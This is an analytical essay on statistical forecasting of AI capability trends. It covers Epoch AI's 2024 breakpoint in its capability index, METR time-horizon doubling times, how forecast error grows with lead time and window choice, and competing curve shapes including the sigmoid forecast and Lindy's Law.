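The simulations and the nine-model example give different results mostly because they assume very different data. In one of the paper's example settings, 600 models come out over ten years, or 15 every three months, and each typically misses the trend by 0.05 units, which is about a month of progress at 0.55 units a year. Three months after the pace doubled, a forecaster who knew the old trend and the date of the change exactly would have a t-statistic of about 6 using all 15 models. In the nine-model example, the same forecaster would have two new models by then and a t-statistic of about 0.7.

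Real data are closer to the nine-model example. Epoch AI scores dozens of models a year, but most are far behind the frontier and provide little evidence about its pace. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 5 came out three days apart in July 2026, but their Epoch scores differ by 16 points, more than a year of progress. In the simulation, nearly every release is close to the trend. The simulated noise of 0.05 units equals about 1.2 points on the public ECI scale, while the record-setting models in Epoch's December 2025 analysis typically missed even the best-fitting bent line by 2.8 points.

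The two tests also use different criteria. The t-test requires the change in slope to be large compared with its standard error, but the simulation's rule uses only the ratio of the slopes. Soon after a supposed break, a few lucky scores can make the second slope steep enough for the ratio to pass the threshold, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. Because the rule doesn't account for this noise, it detects changes quickly but also raises many false alarms.

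### The 2024 acceleration in the ECI

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, they found a breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio, about 1.95, is just below the threshold of 2 they used here, so the change would not have counted as a detected acceleration under their own rule.

For the December 2025 analysis that followed, Epoch AI's researchers relaxed the rules for including old models to get a longer history. This gave them 149 models released since December 2021, 17 of which had set a record. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

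The bent line had a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4 for the straight one, which is equivalent to odds of 5.7 to 1 in its favour if the two were equally likely at the start. Epoch also drew 2,000 new sets of 17 records at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. A similar resampling of the data gave 90% intervals for the estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
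|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Acceleration ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The data therefore favour an acceleration, but its size could be anything from modest to threefold, and its date is uncertain by almost a year and a half. Epoch's figures imply that adding a bend to the trend line reduced the residual sum of squares by 42%, which gives a t-statistic of about 3.2. The threshold is about 3.1 for 17 evenly spaced points when the date of the bend is chosen to fit the data best. The bend therefore narrowly passes a formal test, but only if the errors are independent and all about the same size.

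Some ECI scores are much less certain than others. Gopher, the first record in the series (December 2021), has an ECI of 104, with an interval from 82 to 110, while the interval for GPT-5 Pro is less than five points wide. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, four of them in the first four months of the series. Most of the bent line's misfit comes from three early models: Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

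Those six records do not look much like a steady climb of 8 points a year. The top score rose from 104 to 126 between December 2021 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, and then by less than one point in the next eleven months. If these scores are accurate, progress was fast, nearly stopped, and then became fast again, and April 2024 marks the end of a pause. However, the early scores are too uncertain to establish this. GPT-4's interval alone covers 18 points, and if its true score was a few points lower, the pause was milder. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions much, but without them, the slow period before the break consists almost entirely of the year after GPT-4.

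Data from the following months strengthen the case. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The underlying scores give standard errors of about 0.6 and 1.2 for these slopes, so the gap between them is almost six times its standard error. The calculation ignores errors in the individual scores, and Epoch chose to divide the models this way after seeing how they had performed. Still, the record-setting models have kept up the faster pace for nearly two years, which would be hard to explain by a few lucky scores in 2024. All these estimates predate Epoch's November 2026 switch to a Bayesian method for the index (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), so rerunning them might give somewhat different numbers.

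### What might have changed in 2024

Epoch AI's preferred explanation is the arrival of reasoning models together with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successful attempts. In its April 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch added that developers began using more computing power for each answer at about the same time, which makes the causes hard to separate.

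A breakpoint estimated in April 2024 is compatible with a change in September, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Their release on 12 September came five months after the estimated break and three weeks after the end of its 90% interval, but the bent line has to be continuous, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and then also rise faster, the best-fitting bend comes before the jump, because a continuous line has to start rising earlier to reach the new level. Epoch's two lines from September 2026 show this combination of a jump and a faster rise. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was almost five points above the other one. If extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models.

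Reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation, though, because progress in non-reasoning models also sped up. Their gains averaged 6 points a year, but in Epoch AI's data their top score hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Something had improved before models began to reason at length. Better training data and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers are both plausible causes, but we cannot distinguish between them from the scores alone.

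Results on WeirdML, one of Epoch AI's measures, offer some support for the reinforcement-learning account. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and scores on it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

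Part of the apparent acceleration may come from changes in measurement, namely the new benchmarks of 2024 and more frequent releases. The latter can make progress look faster because a record appears on the chart sooner after a developer achieves it. Epoch AI filled in the days between releases to allow for this, and its main conclusions held.

It is unlikely that the explanation is AI having begun to speed up its own development. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the best models of early 2024 had time horizons of less than ten minutes, too short for them to have done much of the research that went into their successors.

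## How forecast error grows with lead time and depends on the window

Even if progress keeps its present pace, forecasters know that pace only roughly, and a small error in the estimated slope becomes a large forecast error far beyond the last data point. The nine-model example above (12 months of releases, a four-month doubling time and a typical miss of 0.5 doublings) shows how quickly the error grows.

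### The error of a fitted line

Suppose that the true trend is a straight line and that each measurement misses it by an independent error with variance σ². A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, at average date t̄ and average score ȳ. Its forecast for a later date t* is therefore

ŷ = ȳ + b̂(t* − t̄)

where b̂ is the estimated slope. The average ȳ contains the errors of all n measurements, which partly cancel, so its variance is σ²/n. The slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average (135 in the example). Any error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance from t̄ to t*, so it adds (t* − t̄)²σ²/Sxx to the variance of the forecast. The errors in ȳ and b̂ are uncorrelated, so the two variances add. The new model's score will also miss the true line by an error of its own, with variance σ².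 The total is

σ²(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Sxx)

Without the 1, this formula gives the uncertainty about the trend line's position, which is what a confidence band shows. A prediction interval needs the 1 because it has to cover an individual model's score.

For a forecast 12 months after the end of the window, t* is 18 months from the average date, so the terms in brackets are 1, 0.11 and 2.4. Their sum, 3.51, gives a standard deviation of 0.94 doublings. A 95% interval extends 2.36 standard deviations either way, which is 2.2 doublings, or a factor of 4.6. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small because the forecaster also has to estimate σ, from only nine points. If the line is at two hours at the end of the window, the forecast for a year later is 16 hours, with an interval from 3.4 to 74 hours. An error of 2.2 doublings is equivalent to an error of about nine months in the date.

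The factor is 2.9 at a lead time of three months and 10 at 24 months. More than half of the variance at three months comes from the scatter of single models, which no amount of past data can reduce. At 24 months, 86% of it comes from the slope, so a longer window helps a great deal:

| Length of window | Models | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | factor of 6.3 | 40 | 600 |
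| 12 months | 9 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 24 months | 17 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Half a year of data can show a clear upward trend and still be nearly useless for forecasting one year ahead. All these figures are also valid only if a straight line is the right model and remains so.

### Shocks that last

Extrapolating a fitted line assumes that every miss is temporary. If one AI model scores above the trend, the forecast for the next does not start from that higher level. This makes sense if the high score came from a lucky set of tasks. But if it came from a better training method, later models will probably benefit too. A random walk with drift assumes instead that every shock is permanent.

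Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this model to the costs of technologies. With y as the logarithm of cost,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift, or average change per step, and the noise has standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m changes, multiplies it by the number of steps ahead, τ, and adds the result to the latest value. The τ future shocks have a total variance of τK². The estimated drift has variance K²/m, which becomes τ²K²/m after multiplication by τ. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

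K²(τ + τ²/m)

If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, only the first term would remain. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so having to estimate the drift doubles the forecast error variance when the lead time equals the window length. At twice that lead time, it triples the variance.

The average of the changes depends only on the first and last values in the window, because the values in between cancel. The newest measurement therefore affects both the forecast's starting point and its slope. In the nine-model example, a measurement error that doubled the newest model's time horizon would quadruple the random walk's forecast for a year later and multiply the fitted line's forecast by 1.9.

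The choice between the two statistical models affects the width of the interval even more. A random walk with K equal to 0.58 doublings per release would scatter around a fitted line about as much as the AI models in the example do, but its 95% intervals are a factor of 4.5 either way at three months, 46 at 12 months and 760 at 24 months. Nine AI models are too few to tell reliably which description is right. If the misses are temporary, successive changes should have a correlation of −0.5, because a high score makes one change large and the next one small. In a random walk the correlation should be zero. But with only eight changes, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.35.

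AI progress probably falls between the fitted line and the random walk. Much of the scatter in METR's series is measurement error, which does not accumulate. The random walk also allows capability to fall, but the best result to date can't fall, so the bottom of the random walk's interval is too low. However, the fitted line's factor of 4.6 at 12 months is close to a best case, since it assumes that nothing learned in one model carries over to the next.

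### Farmer and Lafond's test

To test whether errors grow this way, Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they took every possible year as a starting point, estimated the drift from the previous five annual changes and forecast all the later years in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them with lead times of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K so that they could pool the results, which was essential because a typical series had only 15 or 20 points.

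The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks were correlated from year to year. A year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by including θ times the previous year's shock in each year's change. With θ at 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly all lead times, but they had chosen that value to produce the match. Estimating θ directly from the series gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected. The test is therefore better evidence for how the errors grow with lead time than for how large they are.

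The selection also involves some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known to leave them out. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not depend on which technologies they included. Even among the 53 they kept, progress at the longest lead times tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

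Forecasts of solar panel prices show how much uncertainty remains even under good conditions. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data, but they still estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

AI forecasters have far shorter records to work from and a much faster trend to predict. The faster trend is also a handicap, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were noisier. Their two fitted relations between speed and noise imply a K of 0.44 to 0.82 doublings per release for something that improves as fast as the time horizon in the example. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of 2.3 a year and the time horizon in the example grows by a factor of eight. Still, the 0.58 used above falls within the implied range, so it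 does not seem to be an extreme assumption.

Forecasting from a variable other than the date may not reduce the error. Wright's law, for example, predicts a technology's cost from how much of it the world has produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this approach with forecasting from the date on the same technologies. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

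### How much old data to keep

Under both formulas, the longest possible window gives the smallest forecast error. Errors for the technology data also fell when Farmer and Lafond increased the window from four annual changes to 16. But the formulas assume a constant pace. If the pace has changed, older data make the forecast less noisy and also bias it towards the old pace. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued that unnoticed shifts in a series' level or trend cause most of the serious forecast failures.

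*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a series with 250 observations around one mean, followed by 250 around another. An average of all 500 falls halfway between the two means, so it misses the current mean by half the difference, however many observations there are. An average of the last 250 is noisier but unbiased. The estimated drift in a random walk is the average of its changes, so the same reasoning applies to estimates of the pace of AI progress.

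Suppose again that the time horizon doubled every seven months in one year and every four months in the next. The average pace over the two years is 0.196 doublings a month, but the current pace is 0.25. If the current pace continues, a one-year forecast based on the average will be too low by 0.64 doublings, or a factor of 1.6.

Whether the forecaster should include the older year of data depends on the noise. In the random walk with K at 0.58, using both years halves the variance that comes from estimating the drift. The expected squared error from the drift is 1.8 with both years and 2.7 with the last year alone, so the forecaster should keep the old data even though the pace has risen by 75%. If the noise is instead temporary errors around a fitted line, the forecaster should use only the last year. A single line through both years is too low by 0.95 doublings a year ahead, and the expected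 squared error of its position is 1.07, compared with 0.63 for a line through the last year alone.

For the random walk, dropping the old data reduces forecast error if the true change of pace is larger than one standard error of its estimate. For the fitted line, the threshold is about 1.25 standard errors. Both are well below the 2.1 standard errors needed to detect a change at a date fixed in advance, or the roughly 3 needed after a search for the date. A forecaster can therefore be right to discard old data before anyone can show that the pace has changed. A forecaster can also be right to keep data from before a change that certainly happened, as M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007.

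The forecaster knows neither the size of the change nor its date. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. If the break was long ago, it is sensible to use only later data. If the pace keeps drifting by small amounts, gradually reducing the weight on older data works better than a sharp cut-off. Short windows can also leave out something important, according to the same paper. Before the financial crisis, forecasters relied on short windows that contained none of the turbulence of earlier decades.

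Where long records exist, researchers can compare windows directly. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows of five to 30 years for forecasting monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from five years to ten, and windows of ten to 20 years did best. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), letting a program choose the window barely reduced accuracy when the underlying relationship was stable. When the relationship was unstable, the program's choice reduced the typical forecast error by at least 28% compared with using all the data. AI forecasters can't count on a similar gain, because a frontier series of nine or 17 models contains very little data for comparing windows.

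Trying several windows and reporting the most striking result creates the same problem as searching for a breakpoint. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that repeating a test over different windows amounts to data snooping, and propose tests that account for the whole range of windows.

### METR's doubling times

The estimates from METR's own data show how much depends on this choice. METR published doubling times for three windows when it changed its task suite in January 2026:

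| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, new suite (95% interval) | Growth in one year, new suite | Growth in two years, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 290-fold |

(For the longest window, METR kept the old scores of the three models from before 2023.) *METR Time Horizons*, the commentary on the release, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or 105 days, which falls between the last two rows. This figure summarises its author's estimates of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for those from 2025 alone. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the time horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year.

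The choice of window hardly matters for a forecast three months ahead. The slowest and fastest rates in the new-suite column give forecasts that differ by a factor of 1.5, well within the scatter of a single measurement. After one year the forecasts differ by a factor of almost five, and after two years by a factor of 22.

The published intervals describe only how well METR knows the past slope on tasks of this kind, so they don't cover this disagreement. METR gives no interval for the window since 2024. On the old suite, the intervals for the 2019 and 2023 windows overlap heavily, so those data alone gave only weak reason to prefer the faster rate. Adding newer models has barely changed the estimates for the two longer windows. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with data up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. This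 stability is reassuring if the pace is constant, but an estimate from a long window would also respond slowly to a real change in pace.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate when AI would have a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The full series gave a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The 2024–2025 trend put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. The 80% interval left out the sources of most of their uncertainty, which they said were possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work.

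Knowing how the data were produced can help where the statistics are weak. For example, the uneven difficulty of METR's tasks is a reason for caution about the windows that start in 2023 and 2024. On the new suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, a difference of 6.5 doublings. Almost half of those doublings are below 30 minutes, in the range that Nguyen and Fithian found to be easy, so later doublings may take longer than the measured pace suggests.

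*METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed-up to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total, so the author expected the old seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027. He also thought progress could accelerate instead, since AI tools might begin to speed up research. One reader pointed out that the 80% time horizons already looked different from the 50% ones. They had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly, and then returned to roughly the earlier slope after o3.

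Many forecasters choose a figure between the projections from longer and shorter windows. In early 2026 Cotra started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and calculated that it would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year at the long-run pace. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. The 131-day doubling time would have given about 42 hours. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast was a little over a quarter of the way from the long-run projection to the faster one.

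The case for leaving out older data is stronger for the ECI than for METR's series. The bend that Epoch AI found in 2024 was about 3.2 standard errors, far above the level at which old data do more harm than good, and later models kept to the faster pace. For METR's series, starting in 2023 or 2024 is defensible for forecasts of up to a year, but a line fitted only to 2025 models has too few points to support a forecast much beyond the next few releases.

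### Significance and forecasting success

A significance test on the existing data can disagree with a check of which line has predicted better so far, so neither is sure to settle such disputes. Inoue and Kilian (2002) explain why in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. An in-sample test uses all the data both to fit the model and to judge whether a variable has predictive value. An out-of-sample test fits the model to the earlier data and scores its predictions of the later data. Economists had often found significant in-sample results that disappeared in out-of-sample tests, and many concluded that the in-sample results were probably spurious.

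Inoue and Kilian showed that in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when no predictive relationship exists, provided that the researcher uses the right thresholds. Out-of-sample tests do not protect against data mining, because a researcher who sees a disappointing result can change the model and try again. They also require splitting the sample, which leaves less data for each part when the sample is already small. In many practical cases, this makes them less likely to detect a relationship that exists. A new trend could therefore be better than the old one and still fail to beat it on a handful of later models.

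Even with the right threshold, a significance test also can't show which line to extrapolate, because it tests whether a relationship exists, not which model will forecast better. Inoue and Kilian note that a forecaster may do better with a model that is wrong. In the random-walk example, the forecast that left out a real change of pace had the smaller expected error.

A short record of forecasts can't show which window is better either. In the fitted-line version of the example, the one-year window is clearly the better choice for a forecast 12 months ahead, but in any single trial its forecast has only about a two-in-three chance of being closer to the actual score than the two-year window's. Someone who ran the comparison once would wait a year for the result and still pick the worse window about one time in three.

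## Curves that fit the past equally well but forecast different futures

The calculations so far fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which assumes exponential growth. Other curves fit METR's data about as well and diverge from that line mostly after the last data point. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts that look years ahead, but how well each curve fits the data gives little basis for choosing between them.

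### Four shapes for one set of data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's version 1.1 results, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for every unknown quantity, the prior, and uses the data to turn it into a new one, the posterior. The reanalysis combines this with item response theory, a standard method in educational testing since the 1960s:

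P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

This equation has the same form as the ECI's, with θ for the AI model's ability, b for the task's difficulty and a for the slope. Difficulty tends to rise with the logarithm of the time people need for a task, but two tasks that take equally long can differ in difficulty.

Ability then depends on the release date through one of four functions. The table gives the date at which each one reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. (Some forecasters have used 125 years as the level at which AI could replace a company's programmers.)

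| Shape of ability over time | Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | Slower or faster than exponential, depending on the exponent | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
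| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four shapes fit about equally well. Each shape's score is the sum of the log probabilities that its fitted curve gives to results left out of the fit, and the scores differ by at most about six points. Because the test leaves out individual results rather than whole later years, it mainly measures how well a curve fills gaps in the past.

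The month in the table seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. If it were the 167 working hours that Kwa and colleagues use, the linear curve would have put the time horizon below one hour in December 2025, when GPT-5.2's was about six hours. The linear curve reaches 167 hours around the end of 2027, about nine months before the table's date.

The gap between the linear and quadratic dates grows from ten months to two and a half years because the two thresholds are so far apart. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings. On the linear curve, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), that takes almost four years. On the quadratic curve it takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling, which is faster than anything in the data the curve was fitted to.

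The reanalysis treats the human times as exact, an acknowledged limitation that makes all the intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler later found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of METR's time horizons by only 14%, though that check could not rule out errors that grow with task length.

### A singularity that the data cannot date

The reanalysis also fitted a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the forecast reflected the prior assumption rather than the data.

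In a common form of such a curve, the time horizon is proportional to 1/(s − t)^m, where s is the date of the singularity. The logarithm of the time horizon grows at a rate of m/(s − t), which rises as the date approaches. If the singularity is ten years away, that rate has risen by 30% over the past three years. If it is 20 years away, the rise is 15%. In the nine-model example, even a 75% rise from one year to the next usually went undetected, so we can barely tell these dates apart using data like METR's. Changing m also offsets most of the difference between the two curves. A singularity next year would be easier to detect, because the growth rate would have quadrupled in three years.

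### What METR's researchers replied

A METR researcher commented on the reanalysis that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier trend poorly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole range best. The reanalysis now includes a fit to all the data. The scores were even closer, within about three points, but none of the smooth curves followed the 2024 bend well.

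Because of the bend in the trend, neither curve fits the early data when extended backwards. A straight line with a 4.3-month doubling time that passes through four hours in December 2025 gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 0.03 seconds, although METR measured two seconds. A quadratic curve through the same starting point and the two dates in the table gives about 11 seconds, but it slopes downward until late 2019, which would mean that AI was getting worse. The straight line misses METR's measurement by a larger factor. The older data therefore count against any shape that must hold unchanged from 2019, but they can't show which shape has applied since 2024.

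The other dispute was about 80% time horizons, which the reanalysis originally described as overstated by an order of magnitude. It argued that METR's figure applies to a task of typical difficulty for its length. Across all tasks of that length, the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, so the average reaches 80% only at a much shorter length. METR's researchers replied that their method already comes close to this average because it fits each curve to all the tasks, both easy and hard. The author accepted that the description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method measures the average either.

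For what seems to have been Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and five for a random one, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR thought five minutes was too low because the reanalysis treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. His own Bayesian model gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. METR (2026) later found that other reasonable curves raised the 80% time horizons of recent models by up to 100%, so METR's figures may be too low rather than too high. The dispute affects the dates less than one might expect. On the linear curve, moving from typical to random tasks delays the one-month threshold by 20 months. It delays the 125-year threshold by the same amount, because it lowers the curve without changing its slope.

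### The sigmoid forecast

The opposite possibility is that growth has already begun to slow. On 9 February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens. METR had put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues dated it to 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

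They also proposed a reason for the slowdown. In their second model, a system's time horizon is its base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. They put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning arrived just as gains from the older methods were running out, so two temporary bursts looked like one steady exponential, and progress would stop without another breakthrough of similar size.

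A theorem in the paper describes the general case of k technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. The product of their sigmoids grows as e^(kx) before the first inflection point. As each technology matures, the growth rate falls by about one, and after the last one the product stays near its ceiling. But the theorem can't describe the speed-up in 2024, because on a logarithmic scale such a product can only slow down. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this problem by switching reasoning on partway through.

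The sigmoid's closer fit is weak evidence for it, as Ge and colleagues largely concede. They evaluated the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, which favours curves with more parameters, and they called the sigmoid a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. They also compared the curves by their squared errors in minutes. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, which means a typical miss of about five minutes, while METR's exponential had one of 340, or about 18 minutes.

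Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-3.5 could do 30-second tasks, so a curve that gives it five minutes is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error is only four and a half minutes. A 20% error for GPT-5 is 27 minutes, which counts 37 times as much after squaring. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. The paper's own results show how misleading the comparison can be. A version of the second model with exponentials in place of sigmoids had an error of 2,875, although METR's exponential is nearly a special case of it. A more flexible curve can always match a special case of itself, so the method of fitting must have caused most of the difference between their errors.

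METR replies to suggestions of this kind that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. If E is the exponential and L the ceiling, the logistic curve is

h = E/(1 + E/L)

When the exponential trend E is at five hours, a ceiling of 100 hours lowers the time horizon by 5%, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers it by 0.5%. No fit could have distinguished the two in late 2025, because the upper ends of METR's intervals were at least four times the lower ends. If E doubles every 131 days, the same ceilings give time horizons of about 70 and 190 hours two years later.

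METR's reply doesn't fully answer Ge and colleagues, who argued that the data had already passed the inflection point. A sigmoid that has reached that point has a definite ceiling, at twice its value at the inflection. On METR's old suite, time horizons were about 90 to 110 minutes in the spring and summer of 2025, so the fitted ceiling must have been a little over three hours. GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on the new suite, and the same increase would raise the ceiling to roughly five hours.

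This forecast failed almost immediately. In December 2025, METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, although the interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes. On 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date, METR published an estimate for Opus 4.6, which it corrected to about 12 hours in March. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so all of it is above the ceiling. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also above the ceiling after the correction for noisy task lengths.

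The second model took longer to test because its curve follows METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend gives a time horizon of only about four hours on that date, so the actual results were well above both curves. Since July, METR has found some abilities still growing exponentially, and the top ECI score has kept rising, from 162 to 174 by November. There is no sign of the plateau so far. The conference version, *Position*, nevertheless has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

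### How long an unexplained trend should last

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks this paper first among premature forecasts of a slowdown. He grants that every exponential process eventually meets a limit, but objects to assuming that the limit is close. He writes that the best approach is to understand what drives the trend. He advises someone who knows nothing about the causes to fall back on Lindy's Law, which he describes as expecting a process to last about as long again as it already has.

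The rule follows from the assumption that the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years, the probability that it lasts at least x more is

T/(T + x)

This equals one half when x equals T. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the median is another seven years, and the probability of a change within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. (He calls the seven years an average, but this distribution has no finite average, only a median.)

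Alexander's figure depends on when the trend began. He writes that the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI dated a 40% speed-up in METR's series to October 2024. Starting from there, the trend was two years old in October 2026:

| Trend began in | Change within 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3% | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| October 2024 | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

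The first row applies to the claim that AI will keep improving, and the second to the claim that it will keep improving at the present pace. Forecasters who extrapolate a recent doubling time need the second claim. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of a change. METR's trend got steeper in 2024, so a 50% probability of change doesn't mean a 50% probability of a plateau.

METR's own history can't validate the rule, because over the life of any single trend, the rule's median estimate of the time remaining is too short in the first half and too long in the second. In October 2023 the trend was about 4.7 years old, so the rule gave an 18% probability of a change within a year, and the change came a year later. Three years earlier, the rule would have given a median of 1.7 more years, and the trend lasted four more.

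A fair test would need trends chosen without knowing how they ended. Alexander picked his other examples, UN forecasts that falling birth rates would level off and official forecasts that solar power's growth would slow, because the forecasters were wrong. His chart of airspeed records is evidence against the rule. Records had been rising for about 70 years when a jet set the current one, roughly 3,500 km/h, in 1976. The rule would have given even odds on another 70 years of progress, but the record still stands. Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have foreseen this, which supports his preference for understanding the causes of a trend.

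His argument works well against people who expect a plateau soon only because all exponentials end. It doesn't refute forecasts based on a specific cause, such as the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Some forecasters think the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Their main argument is that an AI that can do everything people can would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential first. The METR researcher who wrote about the measure's limitations in January calls this a good argument.

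Whether the time-horizon trend will bend upward depends on why AI fails at long tasks. Suppose an AI has a fixed probability q of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It then completes a task of t hours with probability (1 − q)^t, so its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 0.69/q hours when q is small. Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, but the horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero. People also make mistakes, but they finish long projects because they notice their mistakes and fix them. The argument for a bend is stronger if AI systems are learning to do the same, but we can't tell from the time horizon alone whether they are.

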